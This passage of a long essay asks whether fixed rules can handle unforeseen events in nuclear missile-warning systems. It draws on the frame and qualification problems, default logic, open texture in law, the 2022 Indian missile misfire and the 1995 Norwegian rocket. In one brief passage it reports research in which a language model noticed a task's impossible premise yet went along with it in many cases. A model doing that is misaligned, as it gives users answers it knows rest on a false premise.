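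Proof is still worth having. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of a 1993 study by Lutz, reports that in about half of the safety-related program faults on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft (52 and 47 per cent, respectively), the software did not follow its functional requirements. A proof is suited to catching faults like these. It can't catch a mistake in the requirements themselves, and *Intent Formalization* (2026) identifies the user as the only authority on whether those are right. A missile-warning system is an unusually hard case, because its users may know no more than its designers. NORAD's staff could have read and approved a specification for Thule in September 1960 without noticing that it left out the moon.

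### The objection from finite readings

Smith contrasts the partial model with "the actual but infinite world", but there is a good objection to reducing the argument to the claim that finite rules can't cover an infinite world. A program receives only the numbers its sensors deliver, and a digital sensor has only finitely many possible readings. A 16-bit sensor has 2¹⁶, or 65,536. Designers could write a table with a verdict for each one, and a committee that checked one entry a second would finish in about 18 hours. No event, however strange, could produce a reading that was missing from the table.

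Adding sensors makes the table longer, but it remains finite. Two 16-bit sensors have about 4.3 billion possible combined readings. One such sensor, read once a second for a minute, can produce 2⁹⁶⁰ different sequences, roughly 1 followed by 289 zeros. Nobody could write out that table, but a short program can still return a verdict for every line.

An adequate table exists if and only if, for every reading, all the events that produce it have at least one acceptable verdict in common, which the designers can then enter. It does not matter whether the number of possible events is infinite. Infinitely many states of a room produce a reading of 15 degrees, and a thermostat deals acceptably with all of them by turning on the heating. But if just two events produce the same reading and need opposite verdicts, no table can be adequate. *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the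 Four-Variable Model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2014) proves a general theorem of this type, which gives a necessary and sufficient condition for any acceptable software to exist, given what the whole system must do and the hardware that connects the software to the world.

People who write requirements for ordinary machines know this problem. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) describes a zoo turnstile that sends one signal when a visitor inserts a coin and another when a visitor pushes the barrier. If the turnstile sent the same signal for both, no program could tell who had paid. In a similar example from Jackson, a customer wants a lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment doesn't identify passengers, so no program can do this, and the customer has to buy different equipment.

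In Thompson's example of a rule that misfires, a billing program bills every customer for unpaid units, so it sends a bill for £0.00 to someone who has used none. This is easy to correct because the reading "no units" identifies the case, and a programmer can add a line for it. Adding a line doesn't help when the troublesome case has the same reading as an ordinary one.

### Events and readings

Suppose a warning system has a radar that reads 1 if something rises over the horizon and 0 otherwise. It may also have a satellite that reads 1 if it detects heat like a rocket's.

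| Event | Radar | Satellite | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sky | 0 | 0 | No attack |
| Missile attack | 1 | 1 | Attack |
| Moonrise | 1 | 0 | No attack |
| Sunlight on clouds | 0 | 1 | No attack |
| Simulated attack data on the live computer | 1 | 1 | No attack |

With the radar alone and only the first three events, there are two readings and two verdicts, so only four tables are possible. Two of them report an attack when the sky is quiet. The third never reports an attack, so it misses the real one. The fourth reports an attack whenever the radar reads 1, so it gives a false alarm at moonrise. All four tables are total because each gives a verdict for every reading, but none is adequate.

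Adding the satellite gives moonrise and a missile attack different readings. The rule "report an attack only if both sensors read 1" is right for the first four events in the example, including sunlight on clouds, which would have caused a false alarm with the satellite alone. This is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. Of the sixteen possible tables for two sensors, exactly one is right for all four events.

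The fifth event resembles the alarm of November 1979. Neither sensor has detected anything, but both columns read 1 because test software is sending data to the program that applies the rule. With this event included, none of the sixteen tables is adequate.

More detailed readings would help with some of these events. The moon crossed Thule's radar fans far more slowly than a missile would, so a rule about timing could have distinguished them. More detail wouldn't help with the simulation, because its programmers wanted it to look like an attack. To tell a simulated attack from a real one, the system needs input that shows where the data came from. In 1979 the staff got this information by asking the sensors' operators. Engineers could also label all test data. The table would then be adequate for all five events, but it would no longer be adequate if someone ran a test without the label.

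A short list of events can also make a useful sensor look unnecessary. If designers had listed only the quiet sky and the missile attack, either sensor would have been enough to tell them apart, and someone could have cancelled the other to save money. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) gives an abstract example of the same effect, in which either of two inputs is enough to choose correctly between two listed states, but one input becomes necessary once all four combinations of the inputs are possible.

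For any fixed list of events, it may be possible to add enough sensors to separate all the ones that need different verdicts, so it doesn't follow that every set of sensors will eventually meet an event that defeats it. Premise 1 and the record of false alarms are the reasons to expect another row to turn up, and the arithmetic of readings adds no further reason.

The result also depends on which verdicts are available. The table allowed only "attack" and "no attack". If "call a conference" is added, that verdict may be acceptable for a missile attack, a moonrise and a simulation alike, at least in the first few minutes, and an adequate table would then exist again. The members of the conference still have to decide between attack and no attack before the warheads land, and they can do better than the table only if they obtain information the table did not have.

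## The frame problem and the qualification problem

The difficulty of unlisted events also came up in logic in the 1960s, when researchers tried to write down common sense for computers. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes wanted a program that would use sentences in formal logic to prove that a plan leads to its goal, then carry out the plan. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried this on a telephone call. The caller looks up a number in the directory and dials it, and the program has to prove that a conversation follows. The proof failed because nothing in the sentences implied that the caller would still have a telephone after opening the directory, so they had to add a sentence for that. They gave the name "frame problem" to the general problem of describing what an action changes without also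 listing everything it leaves unchanged.

Logicians have largely solved the problem that McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem. Writers often cite it to argue that rules cannot cover the world, but the argument about nuclear warning systems depends on two related problems.

### Counting what stays the same

*The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving it gives it the new position. Suppose someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. Formal logic allows the conclusion that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The solution is to add two statements, called frame axioms, that moving an object does not change its colour and painting it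 does not change its position.

The number of frame axioms grows quickly. A warning centre's computer might keep track of five facts: the alert level, where the bombers are, which way a satellite points, whether a radar is on, and whether test software is running. Suppose it has five commands, each of which changes one fact. Of the 25 pairs of command and fact, five are effects, and each of the other 20 needs its own frame axiom, such as "raising the alert level does not switch off the radar". With 100 commands and 1,000 facts, and five facts changing at each command, the centre would need 99,500 frame axioms.

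One rule could replace all the separate statements of what each action leaves unchanged: a fact stays as it was unless there is evidence that an action changed it. Shanahan calls this the common sense law of inertia. Ordinary logic can't express the law because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a sentence never removes a conclusion. Conclusions drawn from the law of inertia must be open to revision when new facts arrive. For example, moving an object normally leaves its colour unchanged, but that conclusion has to be withdrawn if we learn that the object was moved into a pot of paint.

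Most programmers never meet the frame problem in its original sense, because a program that stores each fact as a variable changes only the variables that an instruction names. McCarthy and Hayes suggested borrowing this feature of programming languages as one possible solution. For a warning system, this form of the problem is a matter of keeping track of which stored facts have changed.

### "A hot plume means a missile"

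The next part of the 1969 paper bears more directly on warning. McCarthy and Hayes returned to their telephone example and listed seven exceptions to the rule that a call leads to a conversation. For example, someone might have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller might be blind, or the company might have printed the wrong number. McCarthy and Hayes could always think of more exceptions, so they judged it impractical to exclude each one. They called "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong" an important problem for artificial intelligence. McCarthy later named it the qualification problem, because each exception adds a qualification to the rule.

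The rule that a hot plume means a missile has the same trouble. In logical notation it is

Plume(*x*) → Missile(*x*)

which is false, because sunlight on clouds can look like a plume. A designer can add the known exceptions one at a time, with ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

Plume(*x*) ∧ ¬Sunlight(*x*) ∧ ¬Fire(*x*) ∧ ¬TestData(*x*) → Missile(*x*)

The list of exceptions may be incomplete, as it was at Thule. Even a complete list would be hard to use, because the rule gives no conclusion until someone has ruled out sunlight, fire and test data. With thirty exceptions, the warning teams would have to rule out all thirty, and in Blair's timetable they have to report four minutes after launch.

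The logicians' answer was to put a single condition in place of the list:

Plume(*x*) ∧ ¬Abnormal(*x*) → Missile(*x*)

and to assume that nothing is abnormal unless some other sentence implies it. Known exceptions become separate sentences, such as Sunlight(*x*) → Abnormal(*x*). Nobody has to rule them out one by one, and a designer who learns of a new exception adds a sentence without touching the rule.

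The hard part was making "assume" precise. The simplest way is the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement missing from a database as false. It works for a railway timetable, because if no 9.15 to Leeds is listed, there isn't one. Applied to a satellite catalogue, it means that any object not listed is not a satellite. That inference would have been wrong around the start of 1961, when a piece of an American satellite puzzled the specialists.

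Raymond Reiter's default logic uses rules of the form "if you believe *A*, and *B* is consistent with everything else you believe, then believe *C*". For the plume, *A* is that there is a plume, and *B* and *C* are both that it comes from a missile. Two such rules can conflict. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, then the rules allow two consistent sets of beliefs about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. In one he is a pacifist, and in the other he is not. A cautious reasoner accepts only what the two sets share, and so draws no conclusion about whether he was a pacifist.

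In McCarthy's own method, circumscription, the reasoner takes every complete description of the world that fits the known sentences, discards any that contains an unnecessary abnormality, and accepts only the conclusions that hold in all the rest.

None of these methods would have identified the moon over Thule as an exception, because no sentence connected it with abnormality. Assuming normality by default lets a rule set give a verdict on every event, but an exception that nobody has listed gets the ordinary verdict, which is wrong. Defaults do make correction easy. In ordinary logic, a fact that contradicts a rule makes the whole set of sentences inconsistent. A default stops applying without causing a contradiction, but only once someone reports that the moon is rising.

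The meaning of "normal" is also unclear. NORAD has had many false alarms and no attack, so if "normal" means "frequent", an alarm is normally false. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, retells an old story about a turkey that gets food every morning and is most confident of its next meal on the morning before the holiday. A warning system that judged what is normal only from its own record would have the same problem. McCarthy and Hayes opposed attaching a probability to every sentence, partly because the necessary information is not ordinarily available. For a nuclear missile attack, there is no record of past cases.

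### The Yale shooting problem

Defaults can also fail when no exception is missing from the list. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed this with an example that became known as the Yale shooting problem, after their university. It has four sentences:

1. At the start, a certain person is alive.
2. Loading a gun makes it loaded.
3. If someone fires a loaded gun at the person, the person dies, which is an abnormality with respect to staying alive.
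4. Every fact persists through every event, unless there is an abnormality.

Someone loads the gun, waits, and fires at the person. Two reasonable defaults are that loaded guns stay loaded and that living people stay alive. Everyone expects the conclusion that the person is dead.

A reasoner who works forward in time reaches that conclusion. Nothing suggests that waiting is abnormal, so the gun is still loaded after the wait, and the shot kills. But a reasoner may also work backward from the end. Nothing yet shows that the person's survival would be abnormal, so the reasoner assumes the person survives the shot. By the third sentence, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded before the wait, so it must have become unloaded during it.

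| | Working forward | Working backward |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | The shot ends a life | The wait unloads the gun |

A history with no abnormality is impossible, because the gun would stay loaded and the shot would kill, which is itself an abnormality. Each history in the table has exactly one abnormality, which can't be removed, so circumscription keeps both. The only conclusion about the person that holds in both is that the person is either alive or dead. Adding the sentence "waiting does not unload guns" would settle which history is right, but that is a frame axiom, and logicians had introduced defaults to avoid writing frame axioms. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in default logic and in a third system, which McDermott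 had helped to invent.

Yoav Shoham's repair was to prefer histories in which abnormalities come as late as possible. The gun would become unloaded during the wait, but the victim would die only at the shot, so this preference selects the history in which the victim dies. Vladimir Lifschitz found a way to express the same preference within circumscription. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg proposed instead that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Roughly, firing a loaded gun at a living person then counts as an abnormality whether or not it happens in the story. The history in which the gun becomes unloaded therefore includes that abnormality too, and the unloading adds another.

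Hanks and McDermott thought the repairs they knew of gave up the original hope that one simple addition to logic would produce sensible defaults in every field. The preference for late abnormalities works in the shooting story because people already know how guns behave. If several years had passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. The preference also leads to odd conclusions about the past. If a driver parks on Monday and finds the car gone on Friday, it implies that the car was stolen at the last moment before she looked.

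In a warning system, a preference for late abnormalities could be worse than odd. Suppose a satellite reports plumes, and fifteen minutes later the radars have found nothing. "A plume means a missile" and "no radar detection means no missile" are both sensible defaults, and one abnormality would explain the conflict, either a misled satellite or failed radars. The satellite's error would have come in the first minute, while the radars could have failed at the last moment. A reasoner who preferred late abnormalities would therefore conclude that the radars had failed and the attack was real, only because of the order in which the sensors report. Without that preference, the logic supports only "attack or no attack", which is a fair statement of the evidence and a reason to telephone the radar sites.

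Logicians later dealt with much harder cases than the shooting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shanahan judges that the frame problem "in its technical guise, is more-or-less solved". Logicians can now derive what stays the same from a correct description of what each action does, without thousands of frame axioms, but people still have to supply that description.

### Knowing what is relevant

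Philosophers adopted the name for a different question. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-examine after an action. Shanahan gives the example of a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard. The cup's location changes and the room's temperature doesn't, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot that knew as much as a person could not check every belief each time it moved. To check only the relevant ones, it would need a way to identify them, and which beliefs are relevant depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of AI, argued that rules for recognising the context would need further rules about a wider context, and so on indefinitely.

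Dennett made the point with three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first pulls out the wagon that carries the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The second works out the consequences of every action, and the bomb goes off just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third has a program for ignoring irrelevant consequences, but it sits still because it is busy identifying thousands of things to ignore.

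A warning system's designers and crews have this problem, but its program doesn't while it is running, because its inputs are fixed and it can use all of them every time. The record of false alarms fits Fodor's view that nothing limits in advance what may turn out to be relevant.

The argument about warning therefore relies on the qualification problem, not the frame problem of 1969, because its first premise is that nobody can finish the list of exceptions. It also relies on the relevance problem to explain why people who have the knowledge still leave exceptions off the list.

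Neither problem proves the premise, though. McCarthy and Hayes showed that a list of exceptions is easy to extend, but this doesn't mean that a particular list will fail in use. Most telephone calls go through, although nobody has completed the list of things that might stop them. The relevance problem also gives only limited support to the fourth premise, that judgement in the moment handles unforeseen events better. The problem is to explain how people see what is relevant, which presupposes that they often do. But McDermott replied to the philosophers that people frequently miss consequences of their own actions even when they have all the information, as novice chess players do. Dennett's robots also fail partly because their time is limited, and a president with seven minutes is under time pressure too.

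Recent writing often fails to distinguish the versions of the frame problem. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) both credit McCarthy and Hayes with the problem of telling which facts matter, which is the philosophers' version. Fauriat, who discloses that a language model wrote his prose, uses the name for the choice of variables in any statistical or engineering model. He argues that whatever a model leaves out is absent from the result and does not widen its margin of error. This is a good point, close to Smith's about models. But a reader who then looks up the frame problem will find that logicians regard it as more or less solved, and may wrongly conclude that the objection to warning rules has been answered too.

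### Whether language models escape

A language model needs no frame axioms or written list of exceptions, because it learns from a vast amount of text in which people mention most of the things that go wrong. *Common Sense Is All You Need* (2025) argues more generally that AI systems can learn what is relevant from feedback and the preconditions of actions by trial and error. Nobody can learn to recognise a nuclear attack by trial and error, so for warning systems the more interesting possibility is that a model can use knowledge it learned elsewhere.

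Researchers have tested this with a question that spread on social media in February 2026. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* treats this as an example of the frame problem, but it fits the qualification problem better because the rule "walk if it is near" has an unstated exception.

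A model's answer of "drive" may reflect the exception or just a bias towards driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *The Model Says Walk* with 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the hidden condition and reverses the answer that people prefer. They define a model's selectivity as *p*₁ − *p*₂, where *p*₁ is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the condition applies and *p*₂ is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every question right when the condition applies but has a selectivity of zero.

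All ten models applied absent conditions, in 12 to 39 per cent of trials, compared with about 10 per cent for human raters. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on absent ones 18 per cent of the time. The models still missed cases like the car wash, where some object has to be present. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, had a selectivity of 0.876, about the same as the raters' 0.867, but the raters' figure is inflated because their own answers were used to select the test questions.

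Missing knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,145 tasks that rest on an impossible premise and include plenty of numbers to calculate with. The best model avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of them. The researchers had selected tasks that provoke failures, so this figure does not estimate everyday performance. When asked about the same facts without the distracting task, the models could often supply them. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway in 44 per cent of the tasks.

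Extra material in the prompt seems to make this worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instructions produced the right answer to the car-wash question every time in a ten-line prompt, but only 0 to 30 per cent of the time in a sixty-line one. These results are for models available by mid-2026, and later models may do better. They suggest that learning from text spares designers much of the work of writing down exceptions, but the model still has to apply the right exception at the right moment, which is the relevance problem.

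The paired test of Li and colleagues would also be a sound test of warning rules. A rule that dismissed every alarm would be right on NORAD's whole record. Only simulated attacks could show that the rule fails, and they would leave out whatever the engineers who wrote them had overlooked.

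## Open texture: when the event is known but the rule's words do not settle it

A rule can fail even after everyone knows what has happened, because the people who wrote it never decided whether its words apply to such a case. On 9 March 2022 an Indian crew launched an unarmed cruise missile by mistake, and it came down in Pakistan. Under a rule such as "if India attacks, strike back", Pakistan would have had to decide whether this was an attack, and more facts about the missile might not have helped. The moonrise over Thule and the test data of 1979, by contrast, misled people about what was happening. The qualification problem is also different, because it concerns unlisted exceptions to a rule whose terms clearly apply.

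### Definitions that run out

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. A term has open texture if its definition has settled every case so far but might not settle a new one. Suppose chemists discover a substance that passes every existing test for gold but gives off a kind of radiation that gold has never given off. The old definition doesn't settle whether this is gold, because nobody had considered the possibility. Chemists could add radiation to the definition, but the next substance might be unusual in some other way. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, quotes Waismann's conclusion that no one can define gold so that "every nook and cranny is blocked against entry or doubt".

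Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "A large rocket" is vague, and an engineer can fix that by writing "a rocket longer than ten metres". Such precision does not remove open texture, because a new case may be doubtful in a respect that nobody thought to measure. Waismann exempted mathematical terms. This fits Smith's examples, in which the programmer could finish the specification for factoring numbers but the buyer could not finish the contract for refrigerators.

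According to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Waismann does not satisfactorily separate points about meaning from points about knowledge, and this distinction matters for warning systems. A radar officer who can't tell whether an echo comes from a missile or the moon lacks knowledge that another sensor may supply. If he knows what the object is but not whether the rule's word applies to it, someone has to decide whether it does.

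The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the term, and his account deals with the second kind of gap. In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961), he imagines a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. The rule plainly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The rule-makers had decided that peace and quiet was worth keeping cars out. They had not decided whether it was worth disappointing children, because the question had never come up.

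Hart thinks that rule-makers have two handicaps "because we are men, not gods". The first is relative ignorance of fact. If the world had a finite number of features, and people knew all of them and all the ways they could combine, legislators could provide for every case in advance. Hart denies that we live in such a closed world, which is premise 1 applied to legislation. The second handicap, relative indeterminacy of aim, follows from the first, because people who have not pictured a case have usually not decided what they want in it.

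Legislators could fix the word's meaning by declaring, for example, that anything with a motor and wheels is a vehicle. Hart accepts that this would make the rule predictable. But it would settle future cases "in the dark", before anyone knew what they were, and some of the results would defeat the rule's purpose.

A rule can give a result nobody wanted even when its words plainly cover the case. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, answered an earlier version of Hart's example by imagining people who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle under any sensible definition, so the rule keeps it out, even though a memorial makes no noise. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as trying to show that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself.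 The truck doesn't show that much, because the rule's words do give a result.

Aristotle made the general point first, in his discussion of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10). He says that laws have to be written in general terms and that some cases do not fit them, through no fault of the law or the legislator. In such cases, he thinks a judge should correct the law by supplying what the legislator would have said if he had been present. This remedy works well for ignorance of fact but less well for indeterminacy of aim, because a legislator who had been present might still have had to make up his mind on the spot.

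### The missile of 9 March 2022

At 18:43:43 Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object 104 kilometres inside India. The object flew south-west, turned north-west, crossed the border about three minutes later, and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29. It damaged some property but hurt nobody. The Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, which reconstructs the flight from official statements and photographs, concludes that the object was very probably a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia.

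Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile along its whole path, from its origin near the Indian town of Sirsa. It was probably wrong about the origin. Indian officials put the launch near Ambala, nearly 175 kilometres away, and the Federation of American Scientists finds this more likely because there is a known BrahMos base there. Indian sources also disputed the map Pakistan published. But Pakistan was right that a real missile had come from India, and it knew when the missile crossed the border and where it landed.

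India's official explanation changed. Two days after the launch, its defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). In August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. One of them, Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court and alleged that others had ignored warning messages on the screen. The air force replied that a crew had left the missiles' combat connectors attached to a junction box. According to The Economic Times, it said this broke written procedures from March 2021.

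All of this evidence comes from India, which refused, or at least did not offer, to share its investigation. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), objected to "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint probe. The Federation of American Scientists adds that India had a financial reason to prefer human error to a technical fault, since it had just agreed to sell the missile to the Philippines for about $375 million. Still, the Indian accounts disagree only about who or what was at fault, and even Sharma, who had good reason to embarrass the air force, described a mistake.

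Even "unarmed" could mean either that the missile had no warhead or that it had one that did not go off. A Pakistani spokesman said on the day after the crash that the missile was "certainly unarmed". Force's *Defence Minister Addresses the Parliament on Missile Misfire into Pakistan* (2022) describes a practice version. But the air force called it a "combat missile" in court papers quoted in The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024), and anonymous sources in Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) said it did not arm itself because it never reached its intended destination. Anyone writing a rule that excused unarmed missiles would have to choose between the two meanings in advance.

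A 2005 agreement requires India and Pakistan to give each other at least 72 hours' notice before testing a ballistic missile, and to keep the tests away from the border. *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (Kimball, 2022) criticises India for taking 48 hours to confirm the misfire despite this agreement. But as Bloomberg News points out, the agreement does not extend to cruise missiles. The launch was also an accident rather than a test, so India could not have given notice of it. The agreement is presumably meant to prevent one side from mistaking a flight for an attack, so its purpose covered the events of 9 March even though its wording did not.

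Pakistan's procedures seem to have allowed for context. Its air force did not try to shoot the missile down, and officials explained that peacetime measures differ from those for wartime or escalation. According to Bloomberg News, Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. This claim rests on unnamed sources, and Pakistan did not confirm it. Other reports support some kind of military reaction, including strike aircraft on high alert. An Indian government lawyer later told the Delhi court that the accident "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire, although he was defending the dismissals and so had reason to stress the danger.

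### What the rule was for

Suppose a perfect sensor had shown Pakistan at 18:44 that an Indian crew had launched the missile by mistake and that it would not explode on anyone. To decide whether the launch counted as an attack, Pakistan would still have needed to know the purpose of its rule about attacks. The table shows whether each of three possible aims for such a rule gives a reason to treat an event as an attack.

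| Event | Aim: deter deliberate attacks | Aim: protect people on the ground | Aim: act before losing one's own forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of nuclear missiles, fired on orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One unarmed missile, fired by mistake | No | Slightly | No |
| One nuclear missile, fired at a city by mistake | No | Yes | No |
| One nuclear burst high in the atmosphere that blinds the radars | Yes | Slightly | Yes |

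With a perfect sensor, the government would know which row it was in, but not which column the authors had in mind. If the authors had pictured only the first row, they had no reason to choose a column, because all three agree there. Better sensors therefore can't remove this difficulty. More foresight could, but only if the authors thought of the third row and decided how the rule should apply to it.

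"Attack" can fairly be read to mean only a deliberate act, which would exclude accidents. But a rule that required proof of intent would be hard to use, because radars don't detect intentions, and it would let an aggressor gain time by calling the first missile a mistake. A government might therefore prefer a rule that treats every incoming missile as hostile until there is evidence that it isn't. STRATCOM's definition of a threat is closer to that, since it covers missiles that could endanger certain places or forces, whatever the intention behind them. A missile like India's would have met that definition if it had been heading for an American ally. Even with such a definition, the people in the conference still have to decide what to do about a threat that nobody intended.

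Hart's chapter contains a stronger objection. He thinks rules work well with little later judgement when one feature of an event is so important that other circumstances rarely change what people think of it. Killings, for example, happen in widely varying circumstances, but legislators can forbid killing outright and list a few simple exceptions, such as self-defence. The objection is that a nuclear attack is surely at least as clear a case as a killing.

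A government that waits for detonations before it retaliates can rely on the plain core of the word "attack", although it will still have to ask who fired and whether they meant to. A government that launches on warning has to apply the word to objects still in flight, which may or may not carry warheads, may be aimed at a city or an empty sea, and may have been launched without authorization. The meaning of "attack" is therefore more open when a launch-on-warning policy relies on it.

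### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was the largest research rocket launched from there, and it reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Forden explains in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that to Russian radar technicians the flight looked like that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile, sent to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear burst high in the atmosphere. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects the president with his military advisers, for the first time. The scientists had notified neighbouring countries of the launch, but the notice apparently did not reach the people who needed it.

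Accounts of the danger differ. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", but reports that officials in Moscow quickly realised their mistake. Forden writes that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. He also argues that Yeltsin's display must have shown no mass attack, because Russian satellites were then watching the American missile fields around the clock. That makes his claim that Russia was poised to launch hard to believe, and the report that officials quickly realised their mistake is probably nearer the truth.

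The rocket is a weaker example of open texture than the Indian missile, because the most urgent question was whether it was a Trident, a matter of fact that its path away from Russia soon settled. But the satellite evidence raises a question about the rule's purpose. The satellites could show that no missiles had left the American fields, which is good evidence against a mass attack, but not whether a single missile that might blind the radars was enough to justify retaliation. Rule-writers who feared an unnecessary war would want to wait for more missiles, while those who feared losing the radars would want a decision before the burst, because Russia would have trouble seeing later missiles. If the rule mentioned only "an attack", its writers may never have chosen between these aims.

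### Why a flawed rule can still be the better choice

Because of open texture, rules will sometimes give bad answers or none. The argument against warning rules also depends on premise 4, which claims that people would do better than rules, and two well-known defences of rules challenge this claim.

The first is Frederick Schauer's in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). He accepts that every rule is a generalisation that will include some cases it shouldn't and leave out others it should include. A perfect decision-maker who ignored the rule and applied its purpose directly would never do worse than the rule, but real decision-makers make mistakes too. Suppose that in 1,000 alarms a rule gives the wrong verdict 10 times, while officers who judge each alarm on its merits are wrong 30 times. The rule is better, even if the officers could explain why each of its 10 mistakes was foolish. Letting them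 depart from it whenever it seemed clearly wrong might bring back most of their 30 mistakes, because they would usually have felt sure of those verdicts as well.

India's part in the 2022 accident supports Schauer. If the air force's account is right, its written procedures were adequate, and the missile flew because people did not follow them. Pakistan's part is evidence against him if Bloomberg News is right, since somebody noticed that the flight did not look like an attack and stopped a reprisal. Counting mistakes is also not enough when some are so much worse than others. If one of the rule's 10 mistakes would start a nuclear war and the officers' 30 would all be needless conferences, the officers are the better choice.

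In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow compares the work that rules and standards require. Someone works out a rule's answer once, in advance, but has to work out what a standard such as "drive with reasonable care" requires afresh in every case. Rules therefore suit common, similar events better than rare, varied ones, which are better left to judgement.

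Suppose that drafting a rule costs 100 and judging a case costs 5. The two approaches cost the same at 20 cases, and the rule is cheaper only beyond that. If applying the rule also costs 1 per case, the break-even point rises to 25 cases, because 100 + 25 = 5 × 25.

By this reckoning, NORAD was right to write rules for everyday alarms. Judging the 999 conferences that Marsh counted would cost 4,995, enough to draft 49 rules. The same calculation favors case-by-case judgment when one nuclear-armed state accidentally fires a missile into another. The Federation of American Scientists mentions only one apparent precedent for the Indian case, a Soviet missile that landed in China in 1986. Judging both cases would cost 10, compared with 100 for drafting a rule.

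A ten-minute deadline changes this sum. Suppose each unit is an hour of an expert's work, so that judging a case properly takes five hours. To finish in ten minutes, the government would need thirty experts working at once without duplicating work or waiting for one another. In practice it will get a hurried judgement instead. Hart notes that with a standard like reasonable care, people may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they fell short. The court can then award damages for a careless driver's mistake, but it has no useful remedy for a mistaken nuclear launch.

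The main cost of judgement under a deadline is therefore the mistakes that come from haste. Let *p* be the chance that the rule is wrong in a given case, *q* the chance that a hurried judgement is wrong, and *M* the cost of a wrong verdict. Leaving out the few minutes of work, the rule is cheaper when

100 + *npM* < *nqM*

If *q* is larger than *p*, the rule is worth writing when *n* exceeds 100 / ((*q* − *p*)*M*). Suppose the harm from a wrong verdict, *M*, is 10,000, the rule is wrong in 1 per cent of cases (*p*) and hurried people are wrong in 3 per cent (*q*). Then *n* must exceed 0.5, so the rule is worth writing even if it is used only once. Kaplow's advice to leave rare events to judgement no longer holds, because the drafters can spend 100 hours on the problem years before anyone faces the deadline.

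That works only for events the drafters thought of. Suppose a new kind of event occurs, and a rule written for something else is wrong half the time, while hurried people are wrong 10 per cent of the time. Then *p* is larger than *q*, the expected loss from mistakes is 4,000 higher each time the rule is used instead of judgement, and the rule remains worse however many cases it covers. All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured *q* for real attacks. But with stakes like these, the cost of drafting hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether the rule or judgement is wrong more often, and how badly, on events the drafters did not foresee.

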